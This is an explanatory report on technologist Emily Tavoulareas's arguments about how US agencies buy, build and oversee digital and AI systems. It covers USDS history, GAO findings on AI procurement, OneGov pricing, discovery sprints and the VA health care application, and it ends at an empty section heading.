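# Emily Tavoulareas on how governments buy, build and oversee AI systems

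## Who Emily Tavoulareas is and what she has said about AI

Emily Tavoulareas is a technologist and researcher who studies how governments use digital technology. She co-founded the first US Digital Service (USDS) team inside a federal agency, advised the US Chief Technology Officer at the White House, and teaches at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. USDS was a White House unit that sent engineers, designers and other specialists to repair public services. It was renamed the US DOGE Service in January 2025.

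Tavoulareas argues that technology is part of a public service, not an accessory to it. She thinks many failures begin with how agencies buy technology, and that a project should start from the people who have the problem. She developed this position through work on websites, benefit applications and the older systems underneath them. Agencies now face similar questions about AI, such as whether to buy or build a system and who on the staff could tell if it went wrong. She has published very little on AI, so anyone applying her argument to it has to supply some of the reasoning themselves.

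### Career

Tavoulareas has a bachelor's degree from William & Mary and a master's in international affairs from American University, according to the Siegel Family Endowment's *Emily Tavoulareas*, a profile from a fellowship she held in 2021–22. From 2013 to 2018 she worked with the White House, as Senior Policy Advisor to the US Chief Technology Officer, and with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. The USDS team she co-founded was inside the VA. Her work there included modernizing the form veterans use to apply for health care, according to the Belfer Center's *Emily Tavoulareas*. She and colleagues at the VA Center for Innovation also tried out human-centered design, in which designers study the people who will use a service and involve them at every step, and then spread it more widely.

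After leaving government, she moved into universities, usually holding several part-time roles at once. By September 2020 she was a fellow at Georgetown's Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and an independent adviser. That month, Harvard's Belfer Center announced her as a non-resident fellow for 2020–21 in *Senior Tech Leaders Join Harvard Kennedy School's Technology and Public Purpose Project*. She later became managing chair of the Georgetown Initiative on Tech & Society, which links the university's technology research and teaching across departments. Georgetown University's *Innovation, Policy and Ethics Topics of Inaugural Tech & Society Week* quotes her on the job: "We are building connective tissue between people and programs."

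Her public biographies differ on which of these posts she still holds. Both fellowships have ended. The Beeck Center's *Emily Tavoulareas* page lists her among past fellows, and the Belfer Center now describes her as a former fellow. Her post as managing chair also appears to have ended. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Emily Tavoulareas* still lists it, but in August 2026 Georgetown Tech & Society's *People* page listed Katie Evans as managing director and did not list Tavoulareas.

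Tavoulareas's most recent biography is probably the one she used as a speaker at FWD50, a Canadian conference on digital government, in November 2025. FWD50's *Emily Tavoulareas* describes her as an independent researcher who teaches at the McCourt School and curates two oral histories, one on the founding of USDS and a forthcoming one on the wider civic tech movement. Her Tech Policy Press author page, *Emily Tavoulareas*, also mentions her teaching and gives her title as adjunct professor and researcher.

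The FWD50 biography also lists her on two advisory boards. One is at Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, but the center's online board list did not include her in August 2026, so that role may have ended. The other belongs to a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials who advise one another on how governments buy, use and regulate technology. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* still listed her on the network's steering committee in June 2026, though with Georgetown titles that she seems no longer to hold. Her teaching at McCourt is the best supported of her current posts.

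### The US Digital Service and its renaming

President Barack Obama launched USDS on August 11, 2014, inside the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its task was to improve and simplify the government's digital services and to advise agencies on information technology, according to *United States Digital Service* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

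People usually trace the United States Digital Service (USDS) to the failure of healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, which broke down when it opened in October 2013 and needed an emergency repair team. The Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* presents that account as incomplete, because technologists had spent years laying the groundwork before the crisis and other teams were already at work across the federal government. Kathy Pham, a founding member of USDS who curates its oral history with Tavoulareas, names two models for it: Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, and Britain's government digital service. The accounts are compatible, since the rescue explains why the White House acted in 2014 and the earlier work explains why it had a design ready to copy. Both accounts come largely from people who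 built USDS, and they have an understandable interest in showing that it was more than an emergency crew.

USDS staff came for short tours of service and worked alongside agency employees. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Our mission*, their disciplines ranged from engineering and design to data science, hiring and procurement. The inclusion of procurement specialists fits Tavoulareas's account of the work in her essay *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not* (2025). She writes that the team's work often started with a broken website, but the underlying problem was more likely a contract, a hiring rule, an outdated or misread policy, or a convoluted office procedure. She emphasizes the word "services" in the unit's stated mission to deliver better services through technology and design.

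On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that reorganized USDS and renamed it the US DOGE Service. DOGE stands for the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, which Elon Musk led at first. The order also created a temporary organization to carry out the DOGE agenda until July 4, 2026, and required agency heads to set up their own DOGE teams. "DOGE" usually means the whole effort, including the temporary organization and the agency teams, rather than just the renamed USDS.

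The unit also left the office of the federal Chief Information Officer and became a separate component of the White House, on a level with the National Security Council. Tavoulareas described this change in *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, a 2025 interview that she and Pham gave to Donald Moynihan, who studies public administration and co-directs the Better Government Lab. She added that some people in USDS had argued for the same promotion in Obama's second term.

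Tavoulareas wrote that less than a month after the renaming, the administration had fired many employees, including the official responsible for information security on the VA's website. Fortune (2025) reported that another 21 resigned on February 25, 2025, saying they would not "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions." In November 2025, the government's personnel office said that DOGE "didn't exist" anymore. Kris Yotam's wiki interprets this to mean that DOGE was no longer a central body and that its work had become part of regular government operations.

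### Civic tech and the vocabulary of government technology

USDS belonged to a tradition that Moynihan calls civic tech. Tavoulareas defined it for Moynihan as designing and delivering technology that improves people's access to and use of government programs. Those people may be members of the public or the employees who run a program.

Tavoulareas dates civic tech to the mid-1990s, when volunteers and small groups outside government began to build local tools for needs that public institutions had neglected. One of her examples is FixMyStreet, a site for reporting potholes and similar faults. Around 2010, some of these people became interested in the internal operations behind public services and went to work inside government. She says a better form can help only so much if the system behind it is unstable. She adds that civic tech now feels to her "more of an ethos than a field."

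Others define civic tech differently. *The New Progressives* (2024), an academic working paper, treats it as a distinct field of administrative practice, often with a social justice focus. Tavoulareas doubts that it is a distinct field. Civic Tech DC, a volunteer group in Washington, acknowledges in *What is Civic Tech* that no definition is generally accepted and offers "people using technology to strengthen civic life." The group contrasts this with "gov tech," which often deals with agencies' internal systems. A new case-management screen for benefits clerks therefore clearly fits Tavoulareas's definition but fits Civic Tech DC's only awkwardly. Her definition also covers AI software that helps a caseworker sort applications, if it makes a program easier to reach or use, even if no applicant ever sees it.

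Procurement is how an agency specifies, buys and manages goods and services from outside suppliers. Tavoulareas told Moynihan that it lies "at the root of many problems." The U.S. Digital Service's *Glossary and Other Resources* gives one reason: federal buying has historically started from requirements, and the technology and the people have ended up out of step. An agency that buys this way lists the features it wants, often long before anyone builds them, and the supplier must deliver them. A system can have every listed feature and still leave people unable to apply for a benefit.

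An agency that buys nearly everything loses in-house capacity, meaning staff of its own who can design, build, judge and change the systems it depends on. It also develops vendor dependence, meaning it cannot run, check or replace a system without the supplier. Tavoulareas does not use either phrase as a set term, but she describes the condition. She writes that over decades the government handed technology to private firms through multibillion-dollar contracts, until most of its employees no longer designed or built systems and only "managed" the contractors who did. The two problems tend to reinforce each other, because an agency without engineers can do little to judge a supplier's work and has strong reason to keep the supplier it has.

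An output is the thing delivered, such as a chatbot on a benefits website, while an outcome is the change in someone's life, such as a benefit that arrives on time. Tavoulareas complains that large public institutions reward the launch of a chatbot, which can happen on schedule while payments stay as late as before. User research means watching and interviewing the people who use a service to learn what they need and where it fails them. A discovery sprint is a short period, usually two weeks at the U.S. Digital Service (USDS), in which a team works to understand a problem first-hand before choosing a remedy. In its guide to the method, USDS recommends a sprint before an agency builds a new tool, when an existing tool has broken, or when the people in charge change.

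### Her writing and talks, and how little of it concerns AI

Tavoulareas's public work consists more of essays, interviews, lectures and oral history than of academic papers. In the 2022–23 academic year she returned to William & Mary to speak to public policy students, record a podcast on technology and democracy, and give a public lecture called "Is There an App for That?" In William & Mary's account of the visit, *How Technology Policy Can Address Human Needs*, her theme is why new technology so often fails to deliver what its promoters promise. She said her VA team's goal was to "understand what people need, and then get it to them."

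Tavoulareas told Moynihan in an interview that in 2024 she wrote about what she calls the deification of quantitative data. She said that policy circles value only what they can measure, and that numbers reveal little about how or why things came to be as they are. She found the same habit in policy schools where she had taught.

Most of the rest dates from 2025. Her essay on DOGE appeared in Tech Policy Press on February 18, and the interview with Moynihan is from the same year. In June, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced the USDS oral history that she and Pham had built from nearly 50 interviews (*United States Digital Service Origins*, 2025). On November 4 she gave a 25-minute talk at FWD50. According to the abstract, FWD50's *Technology is the spinal cord of government* (2025), the talk was to cover technology and power, the harm done by separating policy from the technology it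 relies on, and how design helps make policy workable.

These pieces make essentially the same argument to different audiences. The talk's abstract repeats several sentences from the Moynihan interview almost word for word, and its claim that separating policy from technology is a root cause of government dysfunction comes from the February essay. Tavoulareas argues from experience, with examples from the VA and from colleagues' recollections, and does not claim to have measured how often projects fail or why.

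Tavoulareas's widely available work includes no essay on how an agency should buy, build or oversee an AI system. She mentions AI only in two sentences of the February essay about consumer products, where she complains that technology companies dropped their design methods in favor of AI. Since then, she writes, Google search has degraded, slop has overrun social media, and Apple has had to remove AI summaries from its news app because of inaccuracies. The passage does not mention government agencies. The Moynihan interview, the FWD50 abstract and William & Mary's account of her visit do not mention AI at all. She could have addressed it at FWD50, whose 2025 program included a full online day on AI in June, but she spoke at the November event, on another subject. She may have said more on her own website or in her teaching, which have smaller audiences.

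People and organizations connected to Tavoulareas have said much more about AI than she has, but their views are not necessarily hers. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped launch USDS as a deputy chief technology officer under Obama, testified to the Senate about AI in public services. In *Testimony of Jennifer Pahlka* (2024), she argued that whether AI changes government for the better will not depend primarily on how much the government constrains its use. *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (2025), published three months after Tavoulareas's essay in the same outlet, ties the renaming of USDS directly to AI. Tavoulareas wrote about the renaming and about power over government systems, but she did not connect the renaming to AI. Data & Society, in an earlier description of the collaborative she advises as a committee member, named algorithmic systems among the issues that officials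 need to understand.

The rest of this report therefore attributes a claim to Tavoulareas only where she made it. Where it extends her reasoning about websites and contracts to AI, it marks the inference with phrases such as "applied to AI" or "on her argument." It attributes the opinions of Pahlka, Moynihan and other writers to them by name.

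## Buying AI from vendors and keeping technical skill inside government

Tavoulareas argues against heavy outsourcing because a policy depends on the systems that carry it out. A law that promises a benefit fails if the system for taking applications, checking who qualifies and sending the money doesn't work. Federal agencies have outsourced most of that work. As a result, Tavoulareas argues, the officials responsible for a policy often cannot direct its systems, because they did not build them and may not know enough to change them.

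Tavoulareas gives no figures for this, and the last step of her argument needs the most support. An agency can steer work by supervising a contractor, provided the supervisor can tell good work from bad. So her argument depends more on whether agencies lost the ability to judge code when they stopped writing it than on who writes the code.

Tavoulareas says procurement is at the root of many problems, but she doesn't blame it alone. She told Moynihan that any lasting change must include helping the government buy technology well, and in the same interview she also blamed rules and habits that have built up over decades. Procurement may deserve special attention because a contract can lock in other mistakes. If an agency misunderstands a problem and signs a five-year contract based on that misunderstanding, the supplier has to deliver what the contract specifies, and the agency has to pay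 again to change course.

### What HealthCare.gov shows

The failure of HealthCare.gov in 2013 is the obvious test case. The federal government relied on the site to sell subsidized health insurance in states without their own marketplace. Contractors built it for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and only six people enrolled on the first day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in July 2014 that the cost of the main enrollment system had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million in about two and a half years. GAO mostly blamed requirements that kept changing and gaps in CMS's oversight.

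Pham, Tavoulareas's partner on the USDS oral history, told Moynihan that the rescue showed how tightly health policy and technology were linked. That is hard to dispute, since a major law barely worked for weeks because of a broken website. It is less clear that outsourcing caused the failure, because CMS had kept the job of integrating the contractors' work and did it badly.

The work also stayed with industry during the rescue. Engineers from outside government worked alongside the contractors, and CMS put one of those contractors in charge of coordinating the repair. By mid-April 2014, about 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the federal site. CMS had also replaced its main contractor that January, and GAO found that the new contract grew from $91 million to more than $175 million by June. HealthCare.gov is good evidence that an agency needs people who can direct contractors,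 but much weaker evidence that the agency should build the system itself.

### How agencies have bought AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit that ran from October 2024 to April 2026, is the closest thing to a test of her argument for AI. GAO examined 13 AI purchases: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at the VA, and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials who ran the projects, as well as officials at the Commerce Department. GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they do not represent all federal AI purchases, and much of the evidence is what officials chose to report.

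GAO distinguishes purchases that start from an agency's need from purchases that start from a vendor's offer. Homeland Security, for example, looked for generative AI that could help draft plans to protect communities from natural disasters. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot that the vendor offered as an extra, though GSA had never defined a need for one.

Starting from a need gives an agency time to write contract terms for AI, but it can be slow. VA leaders told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new. Starting from an offer is faster, but the contract may have no terms for AI. Without such terms, the agency is more exposed to unexpected costs and to model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable over time. GAO thinks it is too early to tell which approach works better.

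Tavoulareas wants projects to begin with a problem, so she would presumably prefer that agencies start from a need. But the disaster-planning tool shows that a clear need is not enough. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought the tool through an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and that contract limited the terms it could add. FEMA then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. It had retired the tool by February 2026.

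The finding most relevant to Tavoulareas's argument is that all five agencies reported a shortage of technical experts such as data scientists and software engineers. VA officials buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims said they struggled to decide how to compare the bids because they lacked the expertise. An agency without that expertise has trouble controlling what a system will do even before it signs the contract.

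The Defense Department wanted to move quickly, so it first funded Maven, a program that uses AI to find potential targets in aerial and satellite imagery, without well-defined requirements. Officials then could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the contracts had not specified them. They wrote more exact requirements into later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to test each product before making a larger commitment.

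Price was another difficulty at all five agencies. The Army turned down a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in license fees alone. Officials on another Army project said buyers often budget for training a model and forget the computing infrastructure it will need for years afterward.

GAO mainly criticized the four agencies whose purchases it examined for not systematically recording what they had learned. The VA dropped a tool that scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not document the problem.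 GAO recommended that each agency require officials to collect such lessons, and all four agreed.

This adds to Tavoulareas's account, which is mostly about skills the government gave away. These agencies still had people who noticed the problems, but they lacked a routine for passing that knowledge on to the next buyer.

### The current purchasing rules

The main government-wide rule on buying AI is memo M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memo and covers solicitations issued after October 1, 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. It appears to remain in force, since GAO treated it as current in April 2026, as did OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a July entry in an AI policy database. A companion memo covers how agencies use AI once they have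 it.

Several of the memo's provisions address vendor dependence. Agencies should assemble a team with technical, legal and budget expertise before they buy. They should encourage proposals that let them move their data and models to another supplier, and their contracts should cover data rights and lock-in. OMB also wants agencies to test a product before awarding the contract and throughout its use, with data that resembles the real work and that the vendor cannot see. These instructions are sensible, but following them requires staff that the agencies told GAO they lacked.

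In the fall of 2026, GSA added its own contract language through a "class deviation," which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause would take effect on October 19. The clause lets the government run automated tests on a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse.

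If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the clause also caps the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down at 25% of the value of the affected order. The agency will probably have to pay any cost above that. On a $1 promotional order, the cap would be 25 cents, which would give the agency almost no protection.

The rules now include political requirements as well. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* on an October memo that supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. GSA, by contrast, dropped most of its draft's language about "unbiased AI principles" after commenters objected. It instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have a model prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.

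### Near-free offers and what they cost later

In August 2025 GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under OneGov, its program for negotiating one price for the whole government. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for ChatGPT, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini.

Two of the three vendors have since switched to billing by use. Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that from October 2026 agencies pay OpenAI half the list price for tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI requires no minimum spend and is waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic's replacement offer is a 40% discount on use. Google has kept its price but extended its deal only to February 28, 2027, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

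GSA credits the OneGov AI offers with $1.4 billion in savings. If it measured those savings against list prices, the figure may include savings on much software that agencies would never have bought at full price. The figure also leaves out what agencies will pay now that their staff rely on the tools. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, described agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing."

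GSA chose billing by use for USAi, its shared platform for trying out several companies' models, because it expected most employees to use the tools only lightly. But billing by use makes costs harder to predict. Wilkinson quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

A first-year price can be a poor guide to later costs. Suppose an agency with 10,000 users pays $1 for its first year. In years 2 and 3 it pays for use at a discount, and the bill averages $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year. The discount then ends and the annual bill doubles to $3.6 million. A rival supplier would charge $2.4 million a year. Without preparation, moving to the rival would cost $3 million, because staff would have to rebuild connections to other systems, retest everything and retrain users. If the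 agency had spent $500,000 in the first year preparing to leave, moving would cost only $800,000. These amounts are invented, though the $15 matches the license fee that OpenAI waived.

| Cost over five years (illustrative) | Stay with first supplier | Switch after year 3, unprepared | Switch after year 3, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation in year 1 | $0 | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Bills, years 1–3 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
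| Cost of moving | $0 | $3.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Bills, years 4–5 | $7.2 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Total | $10.8 million | $11.4 million | $9.7 million |

The unprepared agency is so dependent on its vendor that it does best to stay and pay the higher price, even though a cheaper supplier is available. The prepared agency can leave and save $1.1 million. Preparation would include keeping prompts and documents in formats that other products can read, and maintaining the agency's own set of test cases. If the first supplier had never raised its price, the agency would have spent the $500,000 on preparation and gained only some bargaining power.

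A $1 offer can still be a good deal, because an agency can use the cheap year to find out whether the tool helps at all. The danger is that the low price leads the agency to depend on the tool without deciding whether it should.

### When agencies lost access to Claude

Some agencies had to change suppliers in 2026 because of a policy dispute. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Defense Department clashed over AI safeguards, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated prices. The schedule accounted for more than $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal year 2025, according to GSA.

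Agencies including the Treasury, NASA and the Office of Personnel Management told FedScoop they had stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to. Some departments switched to rivals such as OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). On March 26 a federal court paused the order, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic to its previous status. By late October GSA had negotiated the new discount on Claude, while Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon continued.

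The agencies' own government cut off their access to Anthropic's models, whereas the usual worry about depending on a vendor is that it will raise its prices or go out of business. Better contract terms with Anthropic would not have helped. The agencies needed to be able to replace one model with another at short notice. Some of them turned to a rival within days, which suggests that a general-purpose chatbot is fairly easy to replace. A model inside a benefits system would be much harder to replace, because staff would have to check that the new one did not treat applicants differently.

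### Whether agencies can hire the people they need

Critics of in-house capacity can point out that no agency will build a frontier model, one of the most capable models available. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited by GAO, and corporate investment in AI that year exceeded $250 billion. Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government. Agencies also struggle to hire engineers for more ordinary work. FedScoop reported that Tech Force, a federal recruitment program, had 500 engineers by November 2026, roughly half its initial goal.

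This is a decisive objection to building frontier models, which Tavoulareas has never proposed. Applied to AI, her argument implies that agencies need people who can specify what a system must do, test whether it does it, connect it to the agency's other systems and replace it when necessary. Those jobs take far fewer people and far less money than training a model. Maven's staff learned to write better requirements and to try vendors out on small contracts. GSA's USAi team runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to judge whether a new version is worth its higher price. Officials on some of the most sophisticated projects told GAO that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, an agency that can judge the service gives up less by buying the model than it might seem.

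The hiring problem remains, because this smaller job requires the same experts that GAO found in short supply. Sharing them across agencies would help only partly. One GSA team can test models for every agency, but it cannot know how each agency's claims process works or where it tends to go wrong, so agencies would still need some skilled people of their own.

On October 9, 2024, the year before the OneGov offers, Georgetown's Beeck Center hosted a roundtable on the government as a buyer of AI, the third in a series that also covered hiring. CSET, the Georgetown research center that co-organized it, wrote that many questions about buying AI tools and hiring people to work on them "remain unaddressed." The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Tavoulareas had been a Beeck Center fellow, but nothing in the report can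 be taken as her view.

Tavoulareas and Pham told Moynihan that USDS succeeded partly because it had a dedicated recruiting team. But Tavoulareas also said that outsiders who stay too long adapt to the institution and can no longer push it to change. She admitted that, after seeing the damage done by DOGE, she was not sure what to do with that thought. Limiting how long people stay is a problem for AI projects because when a model changes every few months, someone needs to remember how the last version behaved. Short tours may therefore be better suited to starting a project than to looking after it for five years.

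The departures of 2025 made the shortage worse. Pham said that many of the most talented technologists had left the federal government or been forced out, and that some had gone to work for state and local governments. For a study called the Federal Civic Tech Exit Project, Moynihan's Better Government Lab has been interviewing people who were forced out. Their accounts could help show what would bring such people back and what they knew about the systems they left.

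## Starting from people's problems before choosing an AI tool

An agency with a good contract and skilled engineers can still build the wrong thing. Tavoulareas explains how by comparing the USDS mission to improve services with the executive orders behind the US DOGE Service, which call for efficiency, cost-cutting and better software. Tavoulareas concedes that the difference may seem pedantic but calls it foundational, because a team has to look at the people using a service to improve it, but will concentrate on systems if its goal is better software.

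An agency that replaces an old benefits database with a faster one has better technology, but it hasn't improved the service if applicants still wait six weeks for a clerk to approve each file by hand. Removing an unnecessary question from the form might help them more.

The difference between outputs and outcomes is similar, and others have applied it to AI. An opinion piece in FedScoop argues that agencies reporting shorter processing times or lower costs per transaction measure only throughput. That is fair for costs, but a shorter processing time can be an outcome in Tavoulareas's sense if a family gets food assistance two weeks earlier. It is only an output if the file moves faster and then sits in another office.

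### How a discovery sprint works

Tavoulareas and Pham told Moynihan that USDS teams mostly arrived without a solution in mind and began with a discovery sprint. According to USDS's *About this guide*, a sprint team is a small mix of engineers, designers, product managers, procurement specialists and subject experts. It looks for root causes and practical next steps, and leaves building a solution for later.

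USDS's *Conducting the Discovery Sprint* gives a schedule in which, before the first day, the team leader books interviews and the team agrees on what it is trying to learn. The team interviews managers first, then moves quickly to people closer to the work, such as engineers, contractors and call center operators. Interviewers explain that they have come to understand the person's job, not to audit it.

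By the middle of the first week, the team is watching members of the public use the service and forming a first explanation of what is going wrong. At the end of that week, it tests the explanation on senior officials and lists possible recommendations. In the second week, it narrows its findings to a handful, goes back to people with its remaining questions and drafts a report. Writing takes another three to five days, according to USDS's *Writing the report*, and executives hear the results of the "two-week" sprint three or four weeks after it starts.

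The guide illustrates the method with an imaginary agency that is about to spend $6 million on servers because its benefit paperwork is slow. The sprint team finds that one office refiles any request that goes unanswered for a week. The receiving office handles requests in batches and doesn't understand why it gets so many duplicates. Both offices are acting sensibly, and new servers would probably not help either.

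Two weeks is enough to discover a misunderstanding like that, but maybe not a problem that appears only at tax time or an AI model's mistakes about a small group of applicants. And if other people carry out the team's recommendations, some of what the team learned can get lost.

### Who does the work

Tavoulareas and Pham also credit small, semi-autonomous teams backed by the agency's top leaders. Such a team can work with front-line staff who rarely speak to leaders, and then tell the leaders what it saw. At the VA, Chief Technology Officer Marina Nitze had no budget or staff when she and a few colleagues, including Tavoulareas, wrote a booklet on how the department should serve veterans. Nitze handed a copy to the new deputy secretary in an elevator, and within a week he asked her to put it into practice, according to the Belfer Center's *Improving Veterans’ Digital Experience Across Presidential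 Administrations*.

That kind of backing can disappear when leaders change. After the 2016 election, Tavoulareas and others camped out in Nitze's old office, in the secretary's suite, to keep the team visible while some VA staff tried to reverse earlier decisions.

USDS engineers also worked beside agency staff and contractors, who knew the policies and the organization better. USDS hired for both "TQ" and "EQ," meaning technical and emotional quotients, because the technology was often the easy part. At the VA, Nitze used a special hiring authority that let engineers, rather than human resources staff, judge other engineers' resumes. If Tavoulareas is right, an AI project would need someone who can test a model and someone caseworkers will be honest with if nobody uses its recommendations.

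### The veterans' health care application

The best-documented case from Tavoulareas's own work is the online form for VA health care. The old form was a fillable PDF that required Internet Explorer and particular versions of Adobe's software. It failed to open for more than 75% of users, according to VA's *Online Health Care Application* (2016). Matt Cutts, then head of USDS, said in Farrell's *This simple technological fix helped veterans get health benefits* (2018) that users saw an error message with instructions to update Adobe when they needed an older version.

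A veteran named Dominic had written to President Obama about being unable to get care. The VA team watched him struggle with the old form, then use a prototype of a web form that worked in any browser. The team launched the new form on June 30, 2016, and reported early results in USDS's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov*.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online applications per day | 62 (USDS); about 142, from an annual total of 52,000 (Belfer Center) | About 683 over the first 60 days (USDS) |
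| Share of applications made online | 10% in 2015 (USDS) | Goal of 50% in 2017 (USDS) |
| Time to learn about eligibility | Average of 137 days on paper (Cutts, in Farrell) | Within 10 minutes for half of veterans (Cutts, in Farrell) |

Online applications clearly rose a great deal, but the size of the increase depends on the starting figure. If it was 62 a day, they rose elevenfold. But that figure is hard to reconcile with USDS's own statement that 10% of 582,000 applications in 2015 came in online, or about 160 a day, so a four- or fivefold increase is the safer estimate.

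It is less clear how much veterans gained. Some of the new online applicants would otherwise have applied on paper, and none of these figures show how many more veterans enrolled. It is also unconfirmed whether the 50% goal was met. USDS's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services through Vets.gov* (2017) still reported that 90% of health care applications were on paper, although it may have repeated an older figure.

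The comparison of waiting times is impressive but uneven. It compares an average for paper applications with the faster half of people using the new form, whose cases may have been simpler. The old records were also poor. The VA's inspector general examined fiscal year 2015 applications at medical facilities, which handled most applications, and found that only 67 of 127 had the timestamp needed to measure processing time. VA OIG's *Audit of the Health Care Enrollment Program at Medical Facilities* (2017) therefore drew no conclusion about timeliness.

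The new form also caused trouble inside the VA. The systems behind it could not keep up once applications passed 500 a day, and they made errors that staff often had to correct by hand. Nitze refused an instruction to turn the form off, and the teams fixed the main problems after a few hectic weeks. This supports Tavoulareas's view that a service is much more than its website, and suggests that her team had studied the applicants' side of the form more thoroughly than the processing behind it.

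Problems remain for veterans who apply in person or by mail. VA OIG's *Audit of the Healthcare Enrollment Program at VA Medical Facilities* (2026) found that staff had processed 75% of 420 sampled applications correctly. Mistakes in 10% of the sample led to the wrong decision on eligibility or priority for care. The audit did not cover online applications, so it cannot show whether the new form leads to better decisions.

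### The dispute over user research

In her February 2025 essay, Tavoulareas complains that USDS needed ten years to persuade the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) that the law allows user research. OIRA reviews federal forms and surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to spare the public unnecessary paperwork.

An agency generally needs OIRA's approval to ask ten or more people the same questions, such as when a designer wants to know whether ten veterans understand a form. The agency must first invite public comments for 60 days and then for another 30, so the process takes at least 90 days plus the agency's own preparation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Customer Experience Research, Usability Testing, and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025).

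OIRA had already said in July 2016 that much of this work needed no approval. Its then administrator, Shelanski (2016), told agencies in the memo *Flexibilities under the Paperwork Reduction Act for Compliance with Information Collection Requirements* that they could watch people use a digital service and talk to them without a fixed script. USDS's *User Research and the Paperwork Reduction Act* later cited research for the VA health care form, which launched three weeks before the memo, as an example of research the law didn't cover.

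In November 2024, Revesz (2024) clarified in *Supporting Usability Testing Through Paperwork Reduction Act Flexibilities* that agencies could also ask structured questions of any number of people while testing a form, website or service. They still need approval to collect information for statistical claims about cause and effect, or to decide someone's benefits.

Tavoulareas is right about the delay, but OIRA was not the only obstacle. *A win for good government and commonsense* (Bain and Pahlka, 2024) says agency officials had wrongly assumed such testing needed approval, even though OIRA had tried several times to correct them. When OIRA and USDS showed officials a draft of the new memo, the officials still did not think it gave them clear authority. OIRA and USDS rewrote the memo after this feedback, which was in effect user research on their own guidance.

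Under the rule, staff can watch people use an AI chatbot and ask what confused them without waiting for clearance. A survey to estimate how many users across the country got a correct answer would probably need clearance.

### What the USDS oral history can show

Tavoulareas and Pham's account of these methods draws on their oral history of USDS. They spent six years on the archive of nearly 50 interviews, which covers 2009 to 2015 and includes full transcripts, a timeline and their analysis of the lessons.

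Their testimony is good evidence of how the founders understood their work, which obstacles they met and why they made particular choices. Readers can have more confidence in an account of an event when several people independently describe it the same way. The transcripts also let readers check whether the curators' conclusions match what people told them.

The interviews cannot establish that discovery sprints or small teams caused projects to succeed. Both curators were founding members, they interviewed colleagues, and everyone already knew the outcome. A project might have succeeded because it had unusually talented staff or the president's attention. USDS's guide counts more than 160 successful digital products since 2014 but gives no number for failed projects.

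A better test would follow similar projects at several agencies, including canceled ones. Some projects would begin with a sprint and others with a list of requirements. Before-and-after figures are weaker evidence. Veterans' trust in the VA rose from 70.4% in fiscal year 2018 to 79.3% at the end of fiscal year 2023, according to USDS's *Ensuring America’s 18.25 million Veterans have access to the benefits*. The VA relaunched its website in 2018, but much else could have affected trust over those five years.

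### Her passage on AI

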